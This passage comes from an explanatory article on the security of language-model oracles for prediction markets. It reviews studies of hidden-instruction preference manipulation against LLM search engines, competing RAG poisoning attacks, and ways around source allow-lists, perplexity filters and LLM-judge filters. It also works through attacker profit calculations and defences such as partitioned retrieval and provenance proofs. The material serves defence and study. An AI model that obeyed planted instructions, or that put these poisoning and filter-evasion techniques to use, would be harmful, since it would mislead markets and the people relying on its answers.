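Hu's assumption that widespread attacks hurt everyone comes from an earlier experiment. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) tested what they call preference manipulation attacks, in which text on a web page or in a plug-in's description leads a model to favour that page's or plug-in's owner or reject a competitor. They ran the tests in 2024 on two search engines, Bing Copilot and Perplexity, and on plug-ins for GPT-4 and Claude 3. Most of the attacks on search engines used hidden instructions. For plug-ins, wildly exaggerated claims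 were enough, though ordinary praise was not.

On Bing, an attack raised the recommendation rate of an invented camera from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from established brands. An attack also made a news plug-in up to 7.2 times as likely to be selected as its competitors. An attacker could also promote one news site and suppress all the others by placing the attack text on an unrelated page. This worked at most 25% of the time on Bing, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks, but it was hard to trace because in 80% of the successful cases Bing's answer didn't mention the page that contained the attack.

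The researchers then had up to four competing product pages attack at once. Each page's owner had a reason to attack, but as more pages did so, the engines recommended all the products less often. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything. When choosing between news plug-ins, it returned to the neutral one it had preferred before any attacks, or picked none. An oracle that behaved like this would delay the payout instead of making a false one.

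These success rates are out of date, because Microsoft added protections after the researchers reported the problem in March 2024. The researchers also had to tell the engines to look at their pages, which ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches. A survey, *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), concludes that the vulnerability is real, but that the experiments don't show what would happen when many people try this on the open web. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2026 finding that LLM search engines filter out traditional search spam but remain open to manipulation aimed at the model.

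Honest attempts to appeal to the model do much less. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2025), in *C-SEO Bench*, rewrote web pages to make them clearer, more authoritative or better referenced, and found a significant improvement in only three of 54 cases. The best rewriting method moved a retail product up an average of 0.4 places in the model's answer, while putting the page first in the model's input moved it up 2.8. Even these small gains fell towards zero as more of the competing pages were rewritten with the same method, since one page can move up only if another moves down.

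### Experiments with competing poisoners

Planted articles compete for space in the same way. *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) compared seven published methods of planting false documents. Each attacker planted five documents supporting a different false answer, but the system read only five documents in total. Most of the results are for Llama 3 8B, a small open model.

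The ContentPoison attack succeeded 36% of the time on its own, but only 10% of the time when another attack, CorpusPoison, targeted the same questions. The researchers tested this on only 20 questions because ContentPoison takes so long to run. Competition from CorpusPoison also lowered ContentPoison's success rate on two of the other three models tested, but on the third the rate rose from 35% to 45%.

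One attacker's success rate can fall without the system giving more correct answers. The table gives the success rates for four pairs of methods on Llama 3 8B, in the order the methods are named. An answer that repeats both attackers' claims counts as a success for both, so the share of answers containing a planted claim is between the higher of the two rates and their sum.

| Pair of methods | Success alone | Success in competition | Answers with a planted claim |
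|---|---|---|---|
| ContentPoison, CorpusPoison | 36%, 41% | 10%, 43% | 43% to 53% |
| AdvDecoding, CorpusPoison | 49%, 41% | 40%, 24% | 40% to 64% |
| AdvDecoding, PoisonedRAG (black-box) | 49%, 74% | 39%, 34% | 39% to 73% |
| CorpusPoison, GASLITE | 41%, 87% | 0.2%, 87% | 87% |

In the first pair, CorpusPoison gained about as much as it would have with no rival, and the system was wrong at least as often. In the last pair, GASLITE's documents pushed almost all of the rival's out of the search results. Competition may have led to more correct answers in the middle two pairs, but these rates aren't enough to tell. GASLITE stayed above 80% even with three rivals, while most of the other methods fell below 20%. GASLITE can use the internal workings of the search system to make its documents rank highly, which someone publishing on the open web usually can't do.

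Competition sometimes made attacks take longer to compute. The version of PoisonedRAG that uses the search system's internals normally took 265 seconds of computing per question, but 4,155 seconds if GASLITE had already planted its documents. But ContentPoison took less time after every rival than it did alone. Going second also helped attacks succeed. For example, ContentPoison never succeeded when it went first against CorpusPoison, but succeeded 40% of the time when it went second and could see what its rival had planted. An attacker on a prediction market might therefore wait to plant documents until just before the oracle runs its search.

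Chen and colleagues found the same general pattern with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. But they left out yes-or-no questions, which have too few plausible false answers for several attackers to promote. Most prediction-market contracts are yes-or-no questions, so influence mostly can't be split between rival false answers there.

### Whether competition protects the truth

If it rained in Los Angeles, the only false answer that pays out on the rain contract is "no". Two attackers who hold "no" tokens therefore benefit from each other's articles, even if neither knows about the other. They bid against each other for the tokens, which raises c, and each would rather let the other pay for the articles. At Lu and Zhang's flip rates and $1,000 an article, one attacker with $40,000 at stake would plant ten articles, for an s of 89%. Two attackers with $20,000 each would plant only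 three between them, because seven more would cost $7,000 and raise either one's expected payout by only $3,800. That lowers s to 70%, which is no lower than if one of them had acted alone.

Opposition to an attacker who holds "no" has to come from people who hold "yes". Every "no" token in a prediction market has a matching "yes" token, and the total gain from winning is the same on both sides. But the attacker may hold 100,000 tokens in one account while the matching tokens belong to thousands of people, few of whom would spend much to protect a $50 position.

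A standard contest model from economics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. In this model, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending on influence, and a dollar spent on true evidence counts as much as r dollars spent on false evidence. Smaller holders do best by leaving the spending to the largest one, whose stake is H. If both sides then spend what is best for them,

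chance of a correct settlement = rH ÷ (rH + G)

With G at $100,000, the chances are:

| Largest "yes" stake, H | r = 1 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 50% | 91% |
| $10,000 | 9% | 50% |
| $1,000 | 1% | 9% |

When the stakes are equal (r = 1), each side spends $25,000, compared with $1,000 for one unopposed article. The attacker still makes about $22,000 on average after paying $3,000 for the tokens. When r is 10, the attacker expects to make only about $800 after spending on influence, which is less than the tokens cost. But if the largest honest stake is $10,000, the attack is as profitable at r = 10 as it was against an equal opponent at r = 1.

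Nobody has tested this model on an oracle. It assumes that true evidence appears only if somebody pays for it, so it is too pessimistic where genuine reports are plentiful. The value of r probably depends on the question. It should be high for a resolver that finds the official weather record, but may be close to 1 for a forecaster. When Zhang and Stadie's models were given two invented articles that contradicted each other, they largely followed whichever came first.

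*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) examines a similar contest, in which two advocates argue before an LLM judge. The study uses hard legal questions on which experts are likely to disagree, because its authors expect a competent judge to answer straightforward questions correctly whatever the advocates argue. But even a competent judge may get a straightforward question wrong if one advocate can invent facts.

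In other uses of an oracle, only one side may have much money at stake. If a ministry relies on a model's forecast to decide whether to subsidise a product, the manufacturer may gain millions from a false forecast, while each taxpayer loses a few cents. A rival manufacturer might pay to correct the forecast, but it might equally plant false claims if it wants the subsidy for a different product. With an insurance oracle, the insurer has the money and the motive to contest false claims, but when it wants to avoid paying a genuine one, its opponent may be a single farmer. On a blockchain-based market, an operator can compare the largest holdings on each side before settlement, although one person may control several accounts. If the "no" tokens are concentrated and the "yes" tokens are scattered, the operator shouldn't count on traders to supply the evidence for "yes".

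## Choosing, weighting and authenticating sources

An operator who can't rely on traders to supply the evidence for a true answer can decide in advance which sources the oracle reads and how much each one counts. The forum post *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models* gives the simplest argument for doing this. Its 1/n limit for equally weighted sources is a special case of a bound that holds for any weights.

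### What averaging guarantees

Suppose that source j, taken alone, implies a probability pⱼ, and that the oracle gives it a weight wⱼ, with all the weights adding up to 1. The oracle's answer is then

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

If an attacker changes source i's probability from pᵢ to pᵢ′, every other term stays the same, so the answer moves by wᵢ × |pᵢ′ − pᵢ|. Both probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the answer moves by at most wᵢ.

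Suppose ten sources each have a weight of 0.1, and each implies a 5% chance that the rain contract should settle as "no". Corrupting one source completely raises the answer from 5% to 14.5%, and the attacker needs to corrupt five to get past 50%. The bound helps much less when the honest evidence is unclear. If the ten sources had averaged 45%, corrupting one could have been enough to get past 50%.

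The proof also assumes that the attacker corrupts a source the oracle already counts. On the open web, attackers usually add new sources instead. If the oracle gives equal weight to every article it retrieves, ten planted articles alongside ten honest ones get half the weight, and the answer rises from 5% to 52.5%. The oracle therefore has to assign weights to a fixed list of sources rather than to whatever the search returns.

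### Ten outlets and one wire story

If six of the ten outlets reprint the same news-agency story, corrupting the agency changes six terms at once and raises the limit from 0.1 to 0.6. The limit therefore depends on the combined weight of all the sources with the same origin.

Copying of this kind is common. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 and matched 18.9% of them to a near-copy at another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample left out most of the archive and their text-matching program missed reworded copies. Of the 150 matches they labelled, 52 were news-agency copy, 40 were articles shared between titles with the same owner, 22 were other syndicated material, eight were press releases and 27 were false matches. An operator who allows only for agency copy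 could therefore still count one newsroom several times.

Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people. When three outlets carried the same report instead of one, the acceptance rate rose from 6% to 71% for Llama 3.2 and from 21% to 90% for phi4, both fairly small models. Gemini 2.5 Flash already accepted 93% of the claims after one report. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which could be chance.

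A newer model made a similar mistake with medical evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 on several reports about the same treatment, some of them from a single clinical trial. When asked which of two new reports came from an independent study, the model was right in all ten calls on each of three topics. When asked in separate calls to combine the evidence, it counted a second report from the same trial as independent confirmation every time. On two further topics, it made this mistake in four of five calls, and in none after it was told to group the reports by trial. Five topics are too few for a reliable error rate, but they show that a model can recognise that reports share an origin and still count them as independent evidence.

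An operator can group copies of a report before the model sees the evidence. Metales and colleagues inserted claims into 15,084 real articles and showed the model one report from each group of copies. Phi4's acceptance of false claims fell from around 60% to 9% when the copies were verbatim and to 14% when another model had reworded them. Its acceptance of true claims also fell, by 2.4 percentage points, while Llama 3.2's fell by ten points.

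To catch the reworded copies, Metales and colleagues checked whether a later report contained any new names, places or figures. When an attacker added some, phi4 accepted 34% of the false claims. The check also detected only 17% of cases where real journalists had rewritten material from a shared source. It can't catch two outlets that agree to publish the same lie without copying each other, which is easy to arrange for an attacker who owns several websites. Metales and colleagues leave this problem unsolved.

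### When the model does not average

A language model that reads ten articles in one prompt doesn't calculate a weighted average. Kurfali and Östling (2025), in *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, hid three incompatible answers in long documents and found that models almost always picked one without mentioning any uncertainty. One source effectively has a weight of 1, so the bound guarantees nothing.

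Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about a fictional person, organisation or event. Most of the models preferred information from government agencies and newspapers to information from private individuals and social media users. But showing the same social media user's table twice reversed the preference for the government's version. When the researchers instead showed the table once and named two users above it, the models mostly still preferred the government's version. Repeating the text therefore mattered much more than adding a source. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences.

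These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and Zhang, whose forecasters ignored publishers' names. The source may have mattered more in the tables because they gave the models little else to judge by. Metales and colleagues, who used news-style reports, also found that attributing a claim to Reuters, the Associated Press and the BBC didn't make any of their models more likely to accept it.

Explicit warnings have a larger effect. In Schlichtkrull's test, GPT-4.1 relayed 90% of the false or misleading documents without help, 25% with a critical note about the source, and 7% with both that note and a sentence refuting the document. But every document in the test was misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. The notes were also always right, whereas Schlichtkrull reports that the best automated fact-checkers are right about only 60% to 65% of real-world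 claims. Warnings can suppress true information too. When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that several reports were reprints of one story, it rejected every claim about invented people, true or false.

An operator who wants the protection of the bound therefore has to get a separate answer from each source and average the answers outside the model, using fixed weights. A variation is to take medians over separate groups of evidence.

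### Sources that the attacker cannot see

The forum post's second result drops the assumption of averaging. It treats the model as an ideal reasoner that starts with a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule after each signal, or piece of evidence from a source. The signals have to be independent given the truth. This means that if you already know whether it rained, learning that one source was wrong doesn't change how likely another is to be wrong. Two weather stations with their own gauges roughly satisfy this condition, but two newspapers quoting the same station don't.

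The mathematics comes from Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, who wanted to pay forecasters for questions whose answers may never be known. Their system scores each forecast against one made later by somebody with more information. An early forecaster might try to mislead the later one, so they calculated how much influence a single report could have. If the later forecaster has k signals that the first can't see, the bias that the first can expect to cause is at most

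¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest probability that any signal can have, and δ measures how well a signal separates a true "yes" from a true "no". If every source is right 80% of the time, η is 0.2 and 1 − δ is 2√(0.8 × 0.2), or 0.8. Ten hidden sources then limit the expected bias to about ten percentage points, and 20 limit it to about one. Under simple averaging, adding ten honest sources would reduce the limit to about nine points, and adding 20 would reduce it to about five.

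This limit applies to the average effect of a false signal when the attacker sends it without seeing the others. Suppose the model starts at 50% and the ten other sources split five to five. If the remaining source's true signal is "no", changing it to "yes" moves the model's probability of "yes" from 20% to 80%. Ten sources this accurate split evenly less than 3% of the time, but an attacker who can see them can wait for an even split.

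The post calls this assumption crucial and suggests it would hold if the model read many sources too quickly for an attacker to look at them, or if honest reports kept arriving after the tampering. Neither is likely in an ordinary prediction market, where the attacker can read the same news as the oracle and publish just before the oracle searches. An operator could restore some uncertainty by searching at a random time after the event. Random timing still wouldn't stop an attacker who can plant many articles, because the theorem covers only one false signal.

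### Named sources and allow-lists

In practice, operators have simpler ways to restrict what the model reads, and they can combine them.

| Rule | What the attacker has to do | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One named source | Corrupt that source | A single error decides the contract |
| Allow-list | Publish through a listed outlet, or appear to | No listed outlet may cover the event |
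| Required documents | Outweigh documents that the model always reads | The model may follow the false ones anyway |
| Proof of origin | Get false information onto the real page | The proof is valid but the page is wrong |

A single named source has a weight of 1, so the bound gives no protection. Such a source can still be the best choice for something like rainfall, where other outlets would probably repeat the same reading. An allow-list spreads the risk and keeps out websites that an attacker has just created.

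Lu and Zhang tested an allow-list of the 2,000 most frequent publishers in their archive. When the five planted articles came from unlisted publishers, the list cut the flip rate from 74% to 14%, about the level of random variation, without making the forecaster less accurate on clean questions. When they put listed publishers' names on the same articles, the flip rate rose to 77%, because the list relied on a label that whoever supplied the article could set to anything.

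Even without forgery, the choice of publishers matters. Lu and Zhang chose publishers by volume of output, which is weak evidence of accuracy, and an attacker with enough time could publish enough to qualify. A carefully chosen list can still let in false reports, because real news organisations can be fooled, as they were by the invented election polls.

### Proving where a page came from

The cheapest defence against forged labels is for the oracle to fetch each article from the publisher's own website. An ordinary secure (TLS) connection confirms that the page came from the domain in the address. This would have exposed the forged labels in Lu and Zhang's experiment, though they didn't test it. It doesn't help if the operator has mistakenly put a look-alike domain on the list.

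Lu and Zhang recommend verified domains or signed feeds. In a signed feed, the publisher digitally signs each article with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed that exact text, even if the article arrived through an aggregator. However, the publisher has to agree to sign its articles and has to keep the key safe.

TLSNotary, which the forum post recommends, works without the publisher's help. Normal TLS authenticates a page only to the user who loads it. The user's computer and the server share the same keys, so the user could have forged any saved copy. TLSNotary splits the user's keys between the user and a second party, the notary, so that the user can't forge a response alone. The notary then signs a record of the session, which the user can show to others as evidence of what the server sent.

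This would be useful on Delphi, where a market's creator may copy the evidence into the prompt by hand. Traders could check that the creator hadn't altered it. They would still have to trust that the notary and the creator weren't colluding, and that the creator hadn't left out an inconvenient page. TLSNotary also lets users hide parts of a page, so the contract should specify which parts they must reveal.

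Neither method shows that a page's content is true. The edited map of Ukraine would have passed both checks, because the false advance was on the institute's website. A proof made while the false advance was visible would have stayed valid after staff removed it. Requiring two proofs a day apart would catch some short-lived errors but delay the payout.

### Whether one sound document is enough

The forum post also suggests an inclusion list, a set of documents that the model must read regardless of what its search returns. The model then reads a sound source on the list even if planted articles push it out of the search results, but it may still not rely on that source.

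Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, mostly at the University of Waterloo, tested this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025). They used 27 questions about everyday treatments, such as whether zinc supplements help in pregnancy, and documents that human assessors had judged helpful or harmful, plus fabricated documents from an earlier study. GPT-4.1 answered 89% of the questions correctly with no documents and 98% with one helpful document. One document fabricated from scratch lowered its accuracy to 4%, and that of the newer GPT-5 to 3%.

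They then gave GPT-4.1 a sound document and a fabricated one. For questions worded to favour the correct answer, accuracy rose from 2% with the fabricated document alone to 39% when the sound document came first and 45% when it came second, so the model was still wrong more than half the time. Order mattered little here, but Amirshahi (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, later found that it affected models checking scientific claims and news rumours.

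Larger sets of evidence gave more extreme results. With two sound passages and eight fabricated ones, GPT-4.1 answered 4% of the questions correctly when the wording favoured the truth and none when it favoured the false answer. With eight sound passages and two fabricated ones, it answered every question correctly when the wording favoured the truth. With fewer than 30 questions, each accounts for about four percentage points, but the difference between the two mixes is far too large to be chance.

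An ordinary search can easily return mostly fabricated passages. In the researchers' collection, fabricated documents outnumbered sound ones by six to one. A ranking program then chose the ten top-ranked passages for each question, and 94% of them were fabricated. Accuracy on neutrally worded questions was 13%.

Prediction markets may be even harder to defend, because a model resolving a recent event lacks background knowledge of it. GPT-4.1 resisted fabrications better on questions about COVID-19, probably because its training had covered that misinformation more thoroughly. Including one required document is therefore not enough. The operator should fill most of the model's reading with required documents, or the contract should make the required document decisive whenever it conflicts with others.

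### Whether a trusted list makes the model unnecessary

A commenter on the forum post objected that an operator that trusts certain sources can take the answer directly from them, without a language model. This is right for many contracts. A short program can read the rainfall figure from the weather record and check whether it is above zero. The program costs less than a model, and articles can't affect its answer. UMA's bot already handles prices and sports scores this way.

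The objection fails when trusted sources supply the facts but not the answer. Three reliable newspapers might report that two governments have agreed to "pause hostilities", while the contract asks whether they have signed a ceasefire. Someone or something still has to compare the reports with the contract's wording and decide what to do if they disagree. The post's author concedes in the discussion that this gets harder as questions become more specific or subjective. An operator can decide case by case. If the rule can be written before trading opens as a test on a particular number or field, a program should settle the contract.

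### What the restrictions cost the defender

Lu and Zhang's allow-list did not measurably reduce accuracy, but their forecasters were too weak to show much benefit from reading widely. The loss is likely to be greater for local events, which a list of national outlets may not cover at all. Requiring confirmation makes this worse. In a simulation by Metales and colleagues, a rule that accepted a claim only after two apparently independent reports let through 80% of true claims when one in five had a single source, but 22% when four in five did. It still accepted more than 40% of the false claims spread by copying, because the program that detects copies sometimes missed one.

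An oracle that can't confirm an answer has to wait or pass the question to a person. Waiting for an official page can take a day, as it did in the government shutdown market, and traders' money stays locked up in the meantime. Reading a few extra pages is a much smaller burden. Most of the operator's work is finding out who owns each outlet and where it gets its stories, and keeping that information up to date.

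With a short list, the attacker also knows exactly whom to bribe, threaten or hack. The attacker in the earlier example has paid $3,000 for tokens worth $100,000 if the contract settles as "no". If corrupting any one outlet costs $20,000 and always works, the attacker makes $77,000 when the contract depends on one outlet. When it depends on a majority of five, the attacker has to corrupt three and makes $37,000. With a majority of nine, the attacker has to corrupt five and loses $3,000. But if all nine outlets take the story from one news agency that can be corrupted for the same $20,000, the attacker makes $77,000 again.

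## Splitting and filtering the retrieved evidence

A list of trusted outlets can't help with events those outlets don't cover, so many oracles will have to read articles from publishers the operator can't vouch for. The operator can limit the damage in two ways. Partitioned retrieval splits the evidence so that one planted article can affect only one of several separate answers. A passage filter tries to remove planted articles before the model answers. Zhang and Stadie tested both with current models. Each stopped a single invented article but failed against a fairly simple change to the attack.

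### Answering from separate groups of passages

Partitioned retrieval grew out of RobustRAG, which *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) described as "isolate-then-aggregate". RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model searches before it answers. The system retrieves passages as usual and sorts them into groups that don't overlap. The model answers the question once from each group, without seeing the others. A fixed rule outside the model then combines the answers.

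Combining the answers is awkward when they are free text, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" don't match word for word. Xiang and colleagues therefore counted keywords, with each keyword counted at most once per answer. A yes-or-no contract needs only a vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages, each in its own group, and one is a planted passage that has displaced the lowest-ranked genuine one. If the answers from the nine genuine passages are split six to three for "yes", the planted passage can only narrow the result to six to four. In general, the result is safe if the lead among the genuine passages is larger than the number of planted ones, whatever the planted ones contain.

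This allowed Xiang and colleagues to prove results instead of only testing particular attacks. Without an attack, their system answered 71% of a set of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for an undefended system. For 38% of the questions, they proved that planting one passage among the ten could not produce a wrong answer. Published attacks that had succeeded more than 90% of the time succeeded about 10% of the time against their system. They tested early models, such as GPT-3.5, but the proof about voting doesn't depend on the model.

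Larger groups give the model more passages to draw on for each answer but leave fewer votes. Putting all ten passages in one group is the same as ordinary retrieval, where one planted passage can decide the answer.

### How many parts the attacker must capture

Forecasters produce probabilities, so they take a median instead of a vote. With 15 parts, the median has seven forecasts on each side. To push it outside the range of the honest forecasts, an attacker would have to control the median and all seven forecasts on one side of it, which requires capturing at least eight parts. With m parts, where m is odd, the attacker needs (m + 1)/2 of them.

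The attacker may need to capture far fewer parts if the honest forecasts disagree. If genuine evidence puts only ten of the 15 forecasts on the right side of 0.5, changing three of those ten is enough to move the median to the wrong side. The attacker can also shift the median without moving it across 0.5. If the honest forecasts run from 5% to 40%, capturing seven parts can raise the median to the highest remaining honest forecast. That might suit someone trading on small price movements.

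Assigning articles to parts at random, on the other hand, makes the attack harder, because two planted articles may land in the same part and some may land in parts that were already wrong. Reaching eight different parts out of 15 takes about 11 articles on average.

### What another part costs

Adding two parts requires two more model calls per answer and forces the attacker to capture one more part. Zhang and Stadie paid about $0.003 in model fees for each forecast based on a single search, so two more parts would cost about $0.006. The operator could add two parts to nearly 1,700 answers for the price of one $10 article.

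The table shows how many parts would make an attack unprofitable if nobody verified the answer. As before, I assume that losing tokens cost three cents. I also assume that each planted article lands in a different part and changes that part's answer, and that an attacker who captures a majority of the parts gets the false answer accepted half the time.

| Attacker's payout, G | Price of one article | Parts needed | Model fees per answer |
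|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $1,000 | 19 | $0.06 |
| $100,000 | $1,000 | 95 | $0.29 |
| $20,000 | $10 | 1,881 | $5.64 |
| $100,000 | $10 | 9,401 | $28.20 |

Even at $28 in fees, splitting costs less than the $50 assumed earlier for one verification. The difficulty is finding enough genuine news to fill the parts. Dividing Zhang and Stadie's archives into 95 parts would leave only 30 to 48 passages in each, most of them unrelated to the question. A model given a part with no relevant passages can only guess or abstain, and if a planted article lands in that part, no genuine article there contradicts it. Xiang and colleagues point out that once planted passages outnumber useful ones, even a person couldn't work out the right answer from the passages alone.

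Splitting therefore favours the defender when an event has been widely covered and convincing articles are expensive to publish. If the contract concerns something obscure and articles are cheap, the attacker has the advantage no matter how many parts the operator pays for.

It would also be a mistake for the rain contract. The weather record would go into one of the 15 parts and get one vote, while planted articles could fill the others. If the rules make one source decisive, the operator should read it separately and let it overrule the vote.

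### Splitting the search results or the whole archive

Lu and Zhang had their simplest forecaster search the archive once, make a separate forecast from each document it kept, add one forecast made without any documents, and take the median. With one planted article, the flip rate fell from 56% to 18%, close to the 12–13% they attribute to random variation. With five, it fell only from 74% to 52%, because most of the roughly seven forecasts then came from planted articles. The defence also improved accuracy when there was no attack, lowering the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222. These small models tend to answer "yes" more readily the more they read, and reading one document at a time prevents that.

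Zhang and Stadie split the archive before searching. They assigned each passage to one of eight parts by a fixed calculation on its identification number, ran a separate search and forecast in each part, and took the median of the eight forecasts. This should be a stronger defence, because highly ranked planted articles can't crowd into a single list of results. The flip rate was 82% when the attacker's article was included in the evidence for all eight forecasts, and 14% when it was in only one part.

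Splitting the news into eight parts also makes a planted article easier to find, since it competes with only an eighth of the genuine news. A single search of all the news found the planted article on about a quarter of questions. After the split, roughly one of the eight searches found it on a typical question. This does little harm when only one article is planted, but an operator can no longer count on a weak search to keep planted material out.

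When the archive was split among eight forecasts, four planted articles covering the same invented event from different angles raised the flip rate from 15% to 38%. Splitting protected no better than making eight forecasts from the undivided archive. The articles reached only 36% of the forecasts on average, or about three in eight. The attack probably succeeded without reaching a majority because honest stock forecasts are often close to zero and disagree about direction.

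Splitting has drawbacks even when nobody attacks. It changed 21% of decisions (up, down or no call), compared with 9% when Zhang and Stadie reran the undefended version. It also reduced the response to genuine new articles by about a third, since an article that only one forecast sees, true or false, can't move the median much.

Some answers also depend on combining two documents. One article might report that a treaty has been signed, and another that the signatory had no authority to sign it. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, tested a defence adapted from RobustRAG with one planted passage among five. On Natural Questions, where one document can often answer the question, the defence reduced responses containing the attacker's answer by 22 per 100. On HotpotQA, where questions need facts from several documents, it made no difference overall. The need to combine evidence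 may explain the different results, but the datasets also differ in other ways.

### Filters based on predictable writing

Text written by a language model tends to be predictable to other language models. Perplexity measures this. If a model reads a text of N words and gives each successive word the probability p₁, p₂ and so on, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, about as unsure of each word as if it were choosing among three equally likely words. The filter removes any passage with a perplexity below a set threshold.

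In Lu and Zhang's archive, the median perplexity was 2.9 for planted articles and 8.9 for genuine news. A perplexity threshold that wrongly removed 5% of genuine articles caught every planted one, or 92% of them when a different model did the scoring. Lu and Zhang then had their writing model produce less predictable articles, which were just as persuasive. The same threshold caught only 31% of these, and the ones it missed still flipped 67% of opposing forecasts.

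Predictability filters work better against attackers who use the search system's internals to assemble strings of words that rank highly but barely make sense. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reports that filters based on perplexity or paraphrasing stop these strings but not readable planted text. More specialised detectors do not help much against readable text either. Zhang and Stadie ran one on the 230 articles drafted for their prediction-market questions, and it placed 226 of them within the normal range for genuine news.

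### Filters that ask a model to judge

The other kind of filter asks a model whether each passage is fabricated and removes those it judges to be. When Zhang and Stadie added this filter to a single-search forecaster, it removed 99.7% of the invented articles and cut the flip rate from 74% to 23%. That is close to the 20% of opposing forecasts that changed sides when the system retrieved no planted article.

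The filter also removed 34% of the genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine articles that the researchers added to test how the system responded to real news. In 5% of cases it left the forecaster with nothing to read. Many forecasts became too small to act on. Only 37% of the forecasts that were confident without the filter stayed confident and on the same side with it.

The filter's results depend heavily on which model judges the passages. Claude Sonnet 5 caught every fabrication but rejected 68% of genuine passages, while GLM-5.3 Flash caught 92% and rejected 20%. None of these judges could look anything up. An operator who uses one should exempt the contract's named source, or the filter may discard the page that settles the question.

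An attacker can get past the judge by changing one fact in a genuine article. The judge removed only 35% of such articles, and the flip rate was 32% with or without the filter. Inventing an event is more effective when there is no filter, flipping 74% of opposing forecasts. Judges and predictability filters share a weakness, which is that the operator needs to know whether the event happened, but they examine the writing, which the attacker controls.

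### Filters that compare passages

Some filters look for passages that stand out from the other search results. Dahal and Xiong tested one that uses the search system's score for each passage. It intercepted 59 of 60 answers containing the attacker's claim when the results included one planted passage, but none when they included five. The system read five passages, so all of them could then be planted, and presumably none looked unusual beside the others.

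TrustRAG, another filter, groups similar passages and has the model compare them with what it learned in training. It did much better in the same study. Even with five planted passages, the model endorsed the attacker's answer only about 10% of the time on HotpotQA, compared with 71% for the defence based on RobustRAG. But if everything the system retrieved was false, the right answers must have come from the model's memory, which wouldn't cover events after its training.

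When Dahal and Xiong added an instruction telling Llama 3 8B to be careful with unreliable evidence, the share of answers endorsing the planted claim rose from 35% to 61% on HotpotQA and from 42% to 55% on Natural Questions. A newer model might behave differently, but an operator shouldn't add such an instruction without testing it.

Defences can also turn right answers into wrong ones. On 100 HotpotQA questions with one planted passage, TrustRAG seemed to prevent 20 attacks and cause 20 others, judging by whether the response contained the attacker's answer. Dahal and Xiong read those 40 cases and confirmed 16 of the preventions but only six of the new failures. In the other 14 apparent failures, the model had mentioned the false claim to question or reject it. An auditor should therefore compare answers to the same question with the defence on and off, and count the right answers that the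 defence makes wrong. Scoring is easier when the oracle must answer only "yes" or "no".

### The filter and the split together

Copies of an invented story defeat the split but not the judge. An altered genuine article often gets past the judge, but one article can't capture most of the parts. Zhang and Stadie therefore put the judge inside each of the eight parts and retested both attacks. The table gives the flip rates. The undefended version had a 9% flip rate between two runs with nothing planted.

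| Planted in the archive | Split alone | Split and judge | Forecasts that read a planted article despite the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 invented article | 15% | 11% | 0.5% |
| 4 invented, from different angles | 38% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 1 altered genuine article | 12% | 6% | 5% |
| 4 altered copies | 17% | 7% | 15% |
| 8 altered copies | 18% | 14% | 23% |
| 16 altered copies | 26% | 18% | 38% |

Both bypasses failed with four articles. With 16 altered copies, the flip rate was 11 points higher than with four, which met the researchers' preset definition of defeat. But the rate was still only 18%, and with 42 questions, its difference from the 9% noise level could be chance. The researchers did not test more than 16 copies, so it isn't clear where the rate would level off.

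Whether those 16 copies would be worth planting depends almost entirely on their price. If the nine extra points are real and carry over to a contract with G = $100,000, they are worth $9,000 to the attacker, so planting the copies is profitable if each costs less than about $560. At $10 each, they would cost $160 in total, but at $1,000 each they would cost $16,000, which is more than the attacker would gain.

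The defence replaces one model call with 48 (40 passage checks and eight forecasts). Even if a check cost as much as a forecast, the total would be only about 14 cents per answer. The effect on ordinary answers is more serious. With no attack, the combination changed 29% of decisions and discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. The share of forecasts too small to act on rose from 62% to 76%. If an oracle passed those extra 14 answers in every 100 to a person at $50 each, the average cost would be about $7 per answer, about 50 times the model fees. A resolver would probably withhold fewer answers than a stock forecaster, but nobody has measured how many.

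### Claims spread over several documents

An attacker can also divide a false claim among several documents, so that no single one looks suspicious. In *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) wrote five short documents for each question, each consisting mostly of harmless background. They tested the attack on 108 combinations of question set, search method, database and model. Its success rate was an average of 7.6 percentage points higher when the model read five documents instead of two, because more of the pieces reached the model together.

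Adding a clean second database lowered the attack's success rate by 8.4 points, but adding a poisoned one raised it by 11 points. A second source therefore helps only if the attacker can't write to it. Pereira and colleagues also scored how suspicious each document looked, but most of the planted text passed as normal, partly because the scoring gives the most points for stating the false claim outright, which most of the planted documents were designed to avoid.

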